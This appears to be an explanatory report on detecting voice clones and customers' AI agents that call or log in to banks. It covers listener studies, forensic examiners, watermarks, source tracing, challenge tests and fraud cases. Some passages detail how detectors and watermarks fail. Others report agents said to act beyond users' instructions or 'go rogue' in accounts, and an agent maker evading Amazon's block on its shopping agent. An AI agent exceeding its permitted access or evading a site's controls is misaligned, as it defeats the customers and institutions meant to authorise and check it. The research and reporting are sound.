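Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study most often mentioned inflection, breathing and background noise as clues. Background noise had no significant effect on their accuracy, and the worst performers relied on breathing more than the best did. The six recordings that nobody misjudged were all real and contained mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um".

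Software can copy hesitations too. For *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues wrote four scam-call openings with filler words and repetitions, and had both people and commercial stock voices read them. The 22 listeners were right only 37.5% of the time. Most listeners took six of the eight synthetic clips for human and five of the eight human clips for synthetic. Only two people and two synthetic voices read the scripts, so the result may be partly because the two people read stiffly. But it shows that an employee who treats "um" as proof that a caller is human could be easy to fool.

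Telling people to expect an attack may not help them recognize synthetic speech. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to act as content moderators and mark the synthetic parts of 20 recordings. Some believed they were evaluating a promising technology, and others believed an attacker was targeting users. This made no overall difference to their accuracy, and they detected fully synthetic speech at below-chance levels. The scoring was strict because it checked each fifth of a second, so someone who correctly marked one second of a ten-second fake would have missed most of it. Participants also rated qualities such as how mechanical a voice sounded, and those ratings differed between real and synthetic speech, so the listeners may have noticed differences that they didn't mark.

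An employee on a call also has other work to do. Gohsen and colleagues gave their listeners a second task, pressing a button whenever a 3 followed a 1 on a screen, and accuracy fell only from 68% to 66%. The task was easy, and 19 of the 30 listeners found that it made the test no harder. Looking up an account while answering a worried customer takes more thought. Barrington and colleagues expect people to do worse outside the laboratory, where they aren't listening for fakes.

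Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' tests judged longer recordings and unscripted speech more accurately, and the researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 76.7% on unscripted speech and 56.7% on scripted speech. Unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the two effects were hard to separate. The clones repeated what real people had said, so the tests covered how a cloned voice sounds over a longer answer but not whether a machine can keep up a conversation.

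### What forensic voice examiners heard

In the study described earlier, Malinka and colleagues tested two of the three examiners who routinely compare voices for criminal cases in the Czech Republic. Both took an online listening test in English and Czech before one of them analyzed the Czech recordings with forensic software. They judged whether each sentence was genuine or synthetic, using only headphones and no reference recording.

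The examiners detected 94% of the English sentences and 84% of the Czech sentences in full clones made with YourTTS, an open-source system from 2022. For ElevenLabs clones from 2024, they detected 65% in English and 63% in Czech. They work in Czech, so unfamiliarity with English doesn't explain the drop. On the English ElevenLabs clones, they did better than a group of 82 ordinary listeners, with an F1 score of 0.79 against 0.48. But when only one of the four sentences in a recording was a YourTTS fake, they did worse than the ordinary listeners, with 0.68 against 0.90.

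The two examiners in the Czech test disagreed sharply, which the pooled figures don't show. Examiner A accepted all 16 genuine sentences but caught only 4 of the 16 from full ElevenLabs clones. Examiner B caught all 16 clones but accepted only 5 of the genuine sentences. Subtracting each examiner's false alarm rate from their catch rate gives 25 percentage points for A and 31 for B, so they may have heard the difference about equally well, with A much more willing to accept a voice as genuine. A bank with two such employees would treat the same caller differently depending on who answered.

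The two examiners made 46 errors in the Czech test, 44 with low certainty and two with medium. A bank might therefore ask employees to pass calls they are unsure about to someone else, but ordinary listeners' confidence is a less reliable guide to whether they are right. In Gohsen and colleagues' test, confidence was only weakly related to accuracy, and Bhatti and colleagues' listeners were often moderately or highly confident when they were wrong.

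The examiner's software couldn't tell a person from a good clone either, because its likelihood ratio compares only two possibilities, the same speaker or a different one. A good clone is a third possibility that resembles the same speaker. Suppose a bank thinks there is a 50% chance that a caller is Ana, a 25% chance that it is a human impostor and a 25% chance that it is a clone. The software returns a ratio of 32.7, as it did for one ElevenLabs clone. If a clone is as likely as Ana to match that well, the probabilities become 66%, 1% and 33%. The test almost rules out a human impostor, but Ana is still twice as likely as the clone, as she was before.

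The software gives one ratio for the whole recording, which causes a further problem when only part of it is synthetic. The four recordings with a single ElevenLabs sentence had ratios between 6.6 and 85.7, within the range of the genuine ones, and the examiner missed the synthesis in three of them. The examiner flagged a YourTTS recording despite its ratio of 215, after hearing an artifact a few seconds long. Listening can therefore correct the software only when the flaw is audible.

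### Judging a conversation

The tests above use isolated clips, whereas a caller has to respond to what the employee says. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing with it. Its judges instead listened to recorded conversations, mostly 20 to 60 seconds long, and decided whether the second speaker was human.

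Listeners judged three kinds of dialogue. In the first, volunteers talked in a studio with one of nine speech-to-speech systems, which listen and answer aloud. In the second, two people talked to each other. In the third, which Li and colleagues call "pseudo human", text-to-speech software read both parts of a script. In total, 397 people made 2,968 judgments.

| Judge | Human pairs | Human and machine | Pseudo human | All |
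|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.3% | 83.6% | 63.8% | 72.8% |
| Average of nine AI models | 62.4% | 40.1% | 31.3% | 45.3% |
| Best AI model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 57.8% | 72.9% | 57.6% | 62.8% |

People's score of 72.8% was only about six points better than always answering "machine", which would have scored 67% because about two-thirds of the test dialogues had a machine as the second speaker. Always answering "machine" would also have beaten the best AI model. Several of the AI models tended to answer "human" instead. GPT-4o's audio version judged 96% of the human pairs to be human, but also 143 of the 144 pseudo-human dialogues.

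None of the nine speech-to-speech systems passed for human in more than 31% of judgments. The scripted dialogues passed 36% of the time, so the live systems had weaknesses beyond the sound of their voices. To find out what gave them away, Li and colleagues asked other people to rate the dialogues on 18 qualities. The systems scored close to humans on memory and logic. They did worse on rhythm, stress and emotion, rarely used fillers or audible breaths, and were too formal and too quick to agree, apologize or thank. An employee might notice such habits in an agent that improvises its answers, but not in a cloned voice whose words a criminal types or speaks.

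Li and colleagues also trained an AI model on these ratings, and it classified 96% of the test dialogues correctly. It did about as well on three outside datasets, but two contained only human conversations and the third only text-to-speech, so none included an unfamiliar speech-to-speech system.

Some design choices made the machines harder to recognize than they would be on a phone call. Li and colleagues evened out the pauses between speakers, which hid any delay before a machine's answer. They also dropped many human dialogues with interruptions, because many of the systems couldn't imitate them, and discarded any recording in which a system admitted to being an AI. A bank employee can interrupt, notice a delayed reply and ask whether the caller is an AI. But the nine systems date from 2025 or earlier, and a newer agent may answer faster and handle interruptions better.

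## Experiments on telling permitted synthetic voices from forbidden ones

A bank that blocked all synthetic speech would turn away honest customers even if its detector were perfect, because some of them need software to speak. A customer with motor neurone disease, for example, may type words for a synthetic voice to read aloud. Other callers speak aloud and use software that alters their speech. Gerstner expects more calls to use speech synthesis for translation, enhancement and weak connections. King describes voice anonymization, which hides a speaker's identity behind an invented voice but keeps the words and other traits. Some of these systems pick a real person's voice from a database instead, so a customer who only wants privacy could phone her bank in a stranger's voice.

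Existing detectors often misclassify such callers. In the *AUDDT* trial described earlier, a detector marked 82% of enhanced real speech as fake. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* reports that seven published detectors had an average EER of 28.7% on genuine and fake speech that had passed through seven neural codecs. One detector's EER rose from 1% on a collection of ordinary recordings to 51% on the compressed versions. Its developers had trained it on genuine speech that they ran through codecs and labeled as fake, and detectors trained that way were the most likely to reject real people. Training on pairs of compressed and uncompressed recordings cut the average EER to 12.8%, but a bank using the equal-error threshold would still reject about one genuine recording in eight.

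Better training of detectors may eventually help callers whose own speech has passed through software, but not customers who type, because their speech is entirely synthetic. Researchers have therefore tried to identify the person speaking through a synthetic voice, identify the software that produced it, and test whether the caller can do something that software does badly.

### Who is driving the voice

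Gerstner's method, audio avatar fingerprinting, assumes that a voice is synthetic and tests whether its owner is speaking through it. The idea comes from video, where researchers identify the person behind a talking-head avatar by the way the face moves. The speech version applies to software that takes two recordings. A sample of the target voice determines how the result sounds, and the driving speech supplies the words and the way of talking. Gerstner calls the result a self-reenactment if both recordings come from the same person and a cross-reenactment if they come from different people.

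| Who talks into the software | Whose voice the bank hears | Kind of recording |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana's | Self-reenactment |
| A criminal | Ana's | Cross-reenactment |
| Ana | Somebody else's | Cross-reenactment |
| Nobody, because the software reads out text | Ana's | Neither |

No existing collection had both kinds of reenactment, so Gerstner built one from video-call recordings of 46 people, who spoke freely in one part and followed a script in another. A voice conversion system reproduced each person's speech in their own voice (self-driven) and in the voices of the other 45 (cross-driven). This produced 1,899 self-driven files, totaling 4 hours and 45 minutes, and 74,331 cross-driven files, totaling just over 90 hours.

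TitaNet, the speaker verification model that Gerstner had used to detect synthetic speech, failed at this task when used unmodified. Gerstner enrolled each person with synthetic speech that they had driven in their own voice. The model correctly accepted more speech of this kind, but it also accepted other people speaking through the enrolled person's voice and rejected the enrolled person speaking through someone else's. TitaNet had been trained to recognize people by how they sound, which in these recordings depends on the target voice.

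In another trial, the enrollment sample was about two minutes of synthetic speech in various voices, all driven by one person. The model worked for some people but consistently gave the wrong answer for others. Gerstner suggests that the people it failed on had either a very distinctive voice or no distinctive way of talking.

Gerstner then fine-tuned TitaNet, training it further on files labeled by driver, regardless of voice. This moved the model's voiceprints of files with the same driver closer together and those of files with different drivers further apart. Each driver appeared in many voices and each voice had many drivers, so the sound of the voice was no longer a useful clue, and the model had to rely on whatever survives conversion, such as speaking style.

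Gerstner used recordings of forty people for training and six for testing. None of the six appeared in the training files as a driver or a target. The fine-tuned model separated the six drivers better than the original did, but Gerstner shows this only as curves, without an error rate, and calls the result preliminary. Six people are too few to show how often the method would fail, and all the files came from one conversion system. Each person's recordings probably share a microphone and a room, so the model may have learned to recognize those as well as the person's style. Gerstner also notes that a person's style can change with mood and surroundings, which would make enrollment harder.

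Even a reliable version would not show the bank whether Ana had permitted the use of her voice. It could catch a criminal who talks through it, but it would also reject her husband if she had asked him to do so. An agent that reads out generated text has no driver to identify. The rhythm and intonation come from the software and perhaps from the sample of Ana's voice, and a criminal's software could produce them from the same sample. The same problem arises with the customer who types her words, since her way of talking never enters the recording.

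### How an audio watermark works

An audio watermark is a faint signal that software adds to speech so that other software can recognize it later. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes AudioSeal, a system of two neural networks. One network takes finished speech, computes a watermark waveform of the same length and adds it to the speech. The other examines a recording and estimates, for each of its 16,000 samples per second, how likely it is that the watermark is present.

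The two networks train together. The training rewards marks that the detector can find and penalizes marks that a listener might hear. People don't notice a quiet sound that coincides with a louder one at a similar frequency, so the first network learns to hide the mark beneath the speech. During training, San Roman and colleagues also replaced parts of the marked speech with silence or unmarked sound, filtered it, added noise and changed its speed, so the detector learned to find the mark after ordinary editing and to tell where it begins and ends.

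The detector averages its estimates over a recording and reports a mark if the average is above 0.5. The individual estimates can also locate a few synthetic words in an otherwise genuine recording. The mark can carry a 16-bit message that identifies the software. To read it, the detector averages each bit over the marked part and chooses the registered identifier that differs in the fewest bits. San Roman and colleagues found that this method picked the right model out of 1,000 almost every time, even in edited recordings.

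Some other systems detect a mark from the message alone, so they need a rule for how many bits must match. Suppose the message has ten bits, the bank knows what it should be, and an unmarked recording yields random bits. At least nine of the ten bits will match by chance in 11 of 1,024 cases, or about 1.1%. If the bank accepted nine matches, it would wrongly find a mark in about 10,700 of a million unmarked calls. If it required all the bits of a 16-bit message to match, it would expect about 15 such errors. But a poor phone connection can corrupt a few bits, so a stricter rule also misses more genuine marks.

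### Whether watermarks survive a phone call

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that watermarks survive ordinary editing much better than processing by neural networks. In *SoK* (2025), Wen, Innuganti and colleagues tested nine published watermarking systems against 22 kinds of distortion, including added noise, re-recording from a loudspeaker and conversion by AI software, and none withstood them all.

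Neural codecs are especially damaging to watermarks, probably because they keep what they need to rebuild speech that sounds right, and a watermark is designed to be inaudible. In *CRAW*, Chernin and Fetaya (2026) tested five earlier systems on speech that had passed through three such codecs. No F1 score was above 0.252, although four of the systems had scored almost perfectly on speech reduced to the 8,000 samples per second of a traditional phone line. Neural noise suppression also removed many watermarks. A call can therefore lose its watermark even if nobody tries to remove it.

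Chernin and Fetaya's own system scored between 0.83 and 0.99 on the same codecs, two of which were absent from its training. Nearly all the improvement came from training with neural codecs and other realistic distortions, but this training also made the mark audible. An automatic measure of sound quality fell from 4.0 to 3.1, where scores above 4 mean the marked audio is almost indistinguishable from the original. They restored the score to 4.0 by giving more weight to the most useful moments in detection and by removing the mark from the tenth of the sound where it was most noticeable. They also sent each bit three times to recover some of the lost reliability. These additions raised processing time per clip from 21 to 171 milliseconds, a noticeable delay for an agent in a live conversation.

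*Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) found that a watermark's resistance to unfamiliar codecs depends heavily on which codecs its developers used in training, and that a combination of two recent, very efficient ones worked well. *DuraMark* (2026) builds the watermark into speech as a text-to-speech system generates it. Its detector found more than 95% of marks after processing by codecs, vocoders and enhancement software. Listeners rated the marked speech 4.04 for naturalness, compared with 4.35 for real recordings. Each team chose the distortions it tested, so these results don't show how well the marks would survive a determined attempt to remove them.

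### What a watermark proves

A watermark is evidence that a particular tool made or processed a recording, but it doesn't show who asked for the recording or whether the owner of the voice agreed. If the watermark contained an account identifier instead of a model number, the provider could look up the customer. That would help investigators after a fraud, but a bank would need the provider's cooperation to use it during a call.

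The absence of a mark is even weaker evidence. Wen and colleagues point out that marking at the source works only if every speech generator adds a mark, which they consider impractical at scale. A criminal can choose a generator that adds none. Someone with access to the marking software could also mark a recording of Ana's real voice, since many of these systems work on any finished audio.

In the earlier example of 1,000 calls, 80 came from authorized agents and 20 from criminals. If 72 of the agents and 6 of the criminals use products that add a mark, 92% of the 78 marked calls are permitted. A bank that refused all marked calls would turn away 12 authorized agents for every criminal it stopped, because the mark would mostly identify people who had chosen a responsible provider. The bank would also miss the 14 criminals among the 922 unmarked callers.

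Wen and colleagues also describe marks that users add to their own recordings before publishing them. If somebody trains a speech generator on those recordings, the new speech can inherit the mark. Ana could mark her public videos but give her agent's provider an unmarked sample, so a marked clone would probably be one she hadn't authorized. This is the closest a watermark comes to showing permission, but it works only if the mark survives cloning. That is doubtful for systems that copy a voice from a few seconds of sound without training on it.

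### Tracing a recording to its generator

Watermarking needs the cooperation of the tool's maker, but source tracing does not, because it looks for traces that a generator leaves unintentionally. Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring the Unknown*, trained a system that reduces a recording to a list of numbers and compares it with a learned reference point for each known generator. The system names the generator with the nearest reference point or, if none is close enough, reports that the generator is unknown.

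The tracer picked the correct family of generators out of 110 families 99.8% of the time. Neamtu and colleagues also set a threshold meant to flag 95% of recordings from unknown generators, and it wrongly flagged only 2% of recordings from known ones. However, all the recordings came from the same project, and the researchers leave everyday recordings and deliberate evasion to future work.

In *The Hidden Cost of Pairwise Verification in Synthetic Speech Source Tracing*, Firc, Lička and colleagues (2026) tested systems that judge whether two recordings came from the same generator, and found that they did much worse on unfamiliar data. The better systems had equal error rates of 7% to 9% on the collection they were developed with, but all of them had rates of about 28% to 32% on another. At a threshold that wrongly matched one pair in 1,000, they recognized about 1% of the true matches in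 the second collection.

Tracing may also depend on clues that have little to do with the generator. Firc and colleagues trained classifiers to separate particular pairs of generators. The EER was 2% for a pair with the same design but different training data. For two pairs that shared both their design and their training data, it was about 50%, no better than guessing. They also cite work in which a tracer's F1 score fell from about 0.99 to 0.74 when all the recordings were in the same speaker's voice. A bank would face this harder task, because Ana's agent and the criminal would both use her voice. Even a correct answer would identify only the product each had used.

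### Asking the caller to do something difficult

In a challenge–response test, an employee asks the caller to do something on the spot that cloning software does badly. Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) tried 20 such tasks in *PITCH*, including whispering, singing and talking with a hand cupped over the mouth, as ways to catch criminals who talk through real-time voice conversion. The converters learn from ordinary speech and don't model the physics of a human mouth, so unusual ways of speaking should expose them.

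One hundred people recorded 18,600 clips of the tasks and of ordinary reading, half of them on smartphones and half on desktop computers. Mittal and colleagues then used FreeVC, a voice converter published in 2023, to turn each person's recordings into the voices of the other 99. This produced about 1.6 million fakes. An automatic system gave each recording a score for how badly it had come out:

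score = [(1 − C) + W + (1 − R/5)] / 3

Here C is 1 if the recording shows that the speaker did the task and 0 if it doesn't, W is the share of the words' information that was lost, and R is the estimated sound quality out of 5. Suppose the task is to speak with a hand cupped over the mouth. If Ana does this, every word is clear, and the quality is 4, her score is (0 + 0 + 0.2) / 3, or 0.07. A clone with the same quality that loses a tenth of the words' information and sounds as if nothing is covering the mouth scores (1 + 0.1 + 0.2) / 3, or 0.43.

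| Task | Average score of clones | Average score of people | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading normally | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Talking over instrumental music | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| Cupping a hand over the mouth | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| Saying foreign words | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Whispering | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Reading slowly | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Clapping | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

The ten best tasks had an average AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.744 across all 20 tasks and 0.56 for normal reading. Mittal and colleagues chose those ten by their results on these same recordings, so their average might be slightly lower with new callers.

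The tasks also helped human listeners. On a balanced set of the most convincing fakes, listeners were right 72.6% of the time with the ten best tasks and 52.2% with normal reading. Their accuracy rose to 79.4% when they also saw the machine's prediction, and to 84.5% when its prediction replaced theirs if it was more confident. The machine alone was right 87.7% of the time, so involving people lowered accuracy. Mittal and colleagues still want a person involved, because machines make mistakes and a bank can't restore a call it has wrongly cut off.

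These tasks may not work for long. Six of the nine that had seemed useful against a 2021 voice converter in an earlier study no longer worked well against FreeVC. Mittal and colleagues predict that there will always be some task that clones can't do. But they didn't test commercial cloning services, and they left out text-to-speech because the systems they tried captured emotion and intonation poorly. Newer text-to-speech systems can whisper and laugh on request.

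Honest callers can also fail. Mittal and colleagues classed a recording as fake if it scored above 0.25, and anyone who doesn't do the task scores at least 0.33, however good the sound. Ana's authorized agent would therefore fail whenever its software couldn't produce the requested effect, as would a customer with motor neurone disease who speaks through a clone of her former voice. Evaluators judged that even the volunteers had done the task properly in only about 86% of cases, and in only 43% when the task was to hold their nose. Mittal and colleagues say the thresholds need adjusting for people with speech impediments.

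Other tests check the caller's hearing. Audio CAPTCHAs, which websites use to keep programs out, typically play distorted speech and ask what was said. *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven widely used versions and found that AI models solved them easily while many people struggled, particularly those with disabilities. In *When Being Wrong Is Right*, Bao, Dai and colleagues (2026) play sounds that people consistently mishear and accept only the answer a person would give. A program that analyzes the sound accurately gives the correct answer and fails. People passed two such tests 78% and 90% of the time, and a combination of both 76% of the time. But a program that recognizes the illusion could give the human answer on purpose, so the test may favor an agent that pretends to be human over one that reports what it hears.

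A challenge can also test for a secret key instead of a human body. In *CallShield* (2026), one side of the call hides a new random number in the audio as a watermark. The other side's device combines the number with a secret key that both sides share, and hides the resulting code in the audio it sends back. A criminal with a perfect clone of Ana's voice fails without the key, and a recording of an earlier call fails because the number has changed. Ana's agent would pass if she gave it her key, whatever voice it used. But the bank then couldn't tell the agent from Ana, or a payment she had approved from one she hadn't. For that, the agent would need its own key and a signed record of what she allows.

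## Observations from banks, phone lines and websites

Companies already deal with cloned voices and customers' AI agents, but almost nobody has counted the cases. The evidence consists of journalists' demonstrations, frauds that victims or investigators made public, court filings, and remarks to reporters by unnamed bank employees.

### Voice passwords at banks

Several banks adopted speaker verification before voice cloning became cheap. HSBC introduced it for British customers in 2016 as Voice ID. A caller gave account details and a date of birth, then repeated the sentence "My voice is my password" while software compared the voice with the customer's enrolled one.

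In May 2017 the BBC showed that a person could fool HSBC's voice recognition system without any software. The BBC reporter Dan Simmons opened an account, and his non-identical twin got into it by imitating him. The twin could see balances and recent transactions but couldn't withdraw money. He got in on his eighth try because the system let him continue after seven failures. Repeated attempts improve any impostor's chances. If the software accepts a mimic 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, eight of them give a 34% chance of getting in.

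In February 2023 Joseph Cox, a reporter at Vice, got into his own account at Lloyds Bank using a clone of his voice made with ElevenLabs from about five minutes of speech. Early attempts failed, so he adjusted the clone until it worked. The bank's system also asked for his date of birth. A month later Nick Evershed of Guardian Australia used a clone made from four minutes of audio, along with his customer number, to get into his own records at the Australian welfare agency Centrelink.

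Both reporters had the right to access these accounts. In the table of callers, each clone counts as an authorized agent using a synthetic copy of the customer's voice, and the institution lost nothing by accepting it. The demonstrations were alarming because a criminal with the same recording could have made the same call. They don't show how often such a call would succeed, since neither reporter ran a systematic test.

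Lloyds defended its system as safer than the security questions it supplemented, which may be true against human impostors. HSBC UK reported in 2021 that Voice ID had stopped £249 million of attempted fraud in a year, but most impostors at the time had to use their own voices.

Pressure to abandon voice checks grew from 2023. In May of that year Sherrod Brown, then chair of the US Senate Banking Committee, wrote to several large financial firms to ask how they protected customers from cloned voices. In March 2024 OpenAI announced a model that clones a voice from 15 seconds of speech, and urged institutions to phase out voice authentication for bank accounts. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained at a Federal Reserve conference that some institutions still accepted a voiceprint as authentication for moving large sums. Altman had an interest in the matter because he co-founded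 a company that offers proof that a user is human.

### Frauds against employees

In the largest reported thefts involving cloned voices, the thieves tricked employees of companies other than the bank into sending the money, rather than attacking the bank's voice check.

The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2019 that the head of a British energy firm had sent €220,000 (about $243,000) to a supposed supplier in Hungary at the request of a caller who sounded like the chief executive of the firm's German parent company. When the caller asked for more money in a later call, the victim noticed that it came from an Austrian number and refused. The account came from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, which believed that software had produced the voice. The victim recognized the accent and intonation, but a skilled mimic could have copied those too.

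In a larger case, a branch manager in Hong Kong approved transfers of about $35 million in early 2020 after a call in a voice he recognized as a company director's. Emails that seemed to come from the director and a lawyer supported the request. Forbes reported the case in October 2021, citing a court document from an investigation in the United Arab Emirates. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup, also in Hong Kong, sent criminals HK$200 million (about $25 million) after a video meeting in which the other participants were deepfakes of colleagues.

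Even with a perfect detector and perfect speaker verification, the banks in these cases would still have made the payments, because the employees who ordered them were real people with the authority to pay. The employees had been deceived earlier, in conversations the banks could not hear.

According to Bloomberg, a caller imitated the voice of Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, in July 2024. A suspicious executive asked which book Vigna had recently recommended, and the caller hung up. The executive had stopped trying to judge the voice and asked for something only the real Vigna would know.

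Nobody can calculate a fraud rate from such cases, because victims have reasons to keep quiet about losses and few companies announce failed attempts.

### AI agents inside customer accounts

In October 2026, the news site Axios reported that third-party AI agents were operating inside customers' accounts at large US banks (Mills 2026, *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts*). According to the report, the banks trying to contain the risk include Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo. Unnamed sources told Axios that some banks knew of unauthorized access.

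"Unauthorized" here usually means that the agent had the customer's permission but not the bank's. In most of the cases, the customer had given the agent a username and password and allowed it to log in, but most banks' rules require customers to log in themselves. The seven kinds of caller in the earlier table differ in whether Ana permits the transfer, which is a separate question from whether the bank permits the agent.

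Mills's sources also described agents that contacted call centers and agents that seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. The second claim is hard to assess because a bank sees what happens in an account but usually not what the customer told the agent. An unexpected transfer could come from an agent that exceeded its permission, a criminal with a stolen password, or a customer who gave the agent a vague instruction. Mills describes no individual case that would show which of these the banks had encountered.

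One bank executive admitted to having trouble telling one agent from another, and telling an agent that a user had authorized from one that had gone rogue and gained access to an account. Other sources told Mills that many banks generally can't determine whether a user is directing an agent's activity. The theory of detection predicts this difficulty. A correct password is the same string whoever types it, so it carries even less information about the sender than a voice does, and the bank has to rely on context.

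A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank hadn't observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms," but other sources said it had begun to block third-party agents. Both can be true if the bank has seen agents that customers sent but none that had gone rogue. The denial is still evidence against the idea that out-of-control agents are common at every bank Mills names.

The report doesn't give the number of agents, the amount of money lost or the error rate of any methods the banks use to recognize agents. Its sources also have a stake in the issue. The executives who call the situation horrifying work for companies that want to control who reaches their customers' data and that could face claims when money disappears. Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, a bank generally doesn't have to refund a payment made by someone to whom the customer gave the means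 of access, unless the customer has told the bank that this person's permission has ended. It is unclear whether software counts as "someone", and banks don't want to be liable for payments that agents make.

Later coverage added little independent support. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, published a day later, relies on the Axios report and an interview with Mills, who said that in many cases customers had handed their login to an agent the bank hadn't vetted. The broader worry predates the report. Pape (2026), in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, recounts that two industry leaders told a banking conference in June 2026 that banks had not designed their fraud and identity controls for software that acts as the customer.

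### Blocking agents or letting them look

Besides Morgan Stanley's block, Mills reports restrictions on agents at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi, and says that banks are rewriting their terms of service. A spokesperson for Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, advised customers not to give their usernames and passwords to anyone.

A bank can ban AI agents in its contract with customers, but enforcing the ban is harder because the bank must first recognize the agent. An agent that works through the customer's own browser at the customer's usual hours may look much like the customer. Stricter rules for spotting automation could also flag disabled customers who use software to read or operate a screen.

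Most banks already allow read-only access or are moving toward it, according to Mills. An agent with this access can see balances and transactions but can't move money. Budgeting programs such as Quicken have long worked this way. The bank no longer has to work out an agent's intentions before each action, and an agent it misjudges still can't empty the account.

An agent with read-only access can still reveal what it sees. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack*, reports that the agent Grok Bot exposed chief executive Shane Mac's bank balances and spending in his company's chat system after agents had shared one cloud computer. A read-only limit would not have prevented this, because the harm did not depend on moving money.

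Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms*, the contract for the product, describe the weakness behind this incident. Grok Bot may keep files, browser sessions and login credentials in a persistent cloud environment, which a user's different bots may share. Under the terms, customers must not treat the bots as separate security boundaries. Deleting a bot may leave its credentials behind. If Ana lets one bot see her bank account and another post messages at work, she may have unintentionally made it possible for one bot to do both.

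Mills also reports that banks are planning for the day after a serious failure, with ways to secure accounts and restore customers' access quickly.

### Agents that phone companies

Grok Bot also makes phone calls. Elon Musk announced the feature on October 25, 2026, and it became widely available in early November with subscriptions costing $30 to $200 a month (Hembree, *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You*, 2026). The agent navigates phone menus, waits on hold, negotiates bills and books appointments (PYMNTS, *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook*, 2026). The user can read a live transcript of the call.

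The best-known example is a call to the internet provider Comcast. On November 3, Peter Yang, a technology creator, posted a video in which the agent negotiated his bill for about 25 minutes. It turned down three offers of additional services, used a competitor's price to get a lower one, and asked for Yang's approval before accepting the final terms. Yang reported saving nearly $500 a year and getting faster internet. Hembree notes that nobody has checked these savings against Comcast's records, and one successful call that a user chose to publish doesn't show how many fail.

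Under the Grok Bot terms, calls identify themselves as coming from a virtual assistant on the customer's behalf, and the customer may not alter or disable this announcement. The terms also forbid impersonation, fraud, harassment, and marketing or mass calls. They describe how the provider designed the product, which is weaker evidence than a test of recorded calls, but they do mean that a user who wants the agent to pass as human has to break the contract or choose other software.

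The bank has no way to check the announcement's claim about who sent the agent. At first the phone number didn't help either, because the provider assigned temporary numbers, which it can reclaim and give to someone else. In the earlier worked example, the chance that a call was permitted rose from 25% to 75% when it came from a number that Ana's agent had used before. The bank loses that evidence if the number is temporary, and could be misled by it if the number has been reassigned.

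But within weeks, by December 4, 2026, calls could come from the user's own verified number, according to EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users*. The user must approve each call before it starts, and can join it or cut it off. A bank can now match the call to Ana's number on file, but it can no longer use the number to tell Ana from her agent. The bank doesn't receive her approval, which goes to the provider and covers the call as a whole rather than each thing the agent agrees to.

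The terms make the customer "caller of record" and solely responsible for the calls, including compliance with laws on robocalls, caller ID and recording. The customer is responsible even for actions they didn't intend, anticipate or authorize. The provider accepts liability only for harm directly caused by its gross negligence or willful misconduct. Under these terms, Ana would be responsible if her agent agreed to a two-year contract that she never wanted.

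This clause binds Ana and the provider, but not the company that took the call, which never signed it. Hembree points out that a provider's terms don't decide every question of liability. Under these terms, Ana also authorizes anything the agent starts by itself within the access she has given it. If she connects an account without setting a limit, a large transfer counts as permitted, even if she had only the electricity bill in mind. If a bank asked the provider whether Ana had authorized a payment, the provider could give a yes that she would dispute.

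### Amazon's suit over a shopping agent

The dispute about whether an AI agent needs a company's permission as well as the customer's has gone furthest in court over shopping. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with a built-in agent called the Assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon objects that the agent browses as though it were the customer.

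PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives the timeline in Amazon's complaint. Amazon put up a technical barrier to Comet on August 19, 2025, and Perplexity released a version that evaded it within 24 hours. Amazon then contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September. Kaba (2025), a lawyer for Amazon, demanded in an October 31 letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, that Perplexity stop using agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites. Amazon sued in November.

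These are one side's allegations. If the 24-hour figure is right, it shows how quickly an agent's maker can get around a barrier. Amazon could sue Perplexity because it is an identifiable company, but a bank would have less leverage over an anonymous criminal.

Browsers normally send each site their name and version in a line of text called a user-agent string, and an agent could identify itself there. Amazon alleges that Comet entered its store without identifying itself. PPC Land reports that Amazon also alleges Perplexity's chief executive did not deny this. A declaration would not have proved anything, since any program can send any text, but it would have let Amazon recognize an honest agent.

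Amazon won the first ruling on March 9, 2026, when District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' password-protected accounts while the case continued. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Comet entered the accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On that view, Ana could not let an agent into her own account if the site forbade it. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

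On August 4 the Ninth Circuit vacated the order. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, punishes whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorization. According to a law firm's summary, Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges held that a person, not a software tool, does the accessing, and that here the person was the user, with the help of Perplexity's agent.

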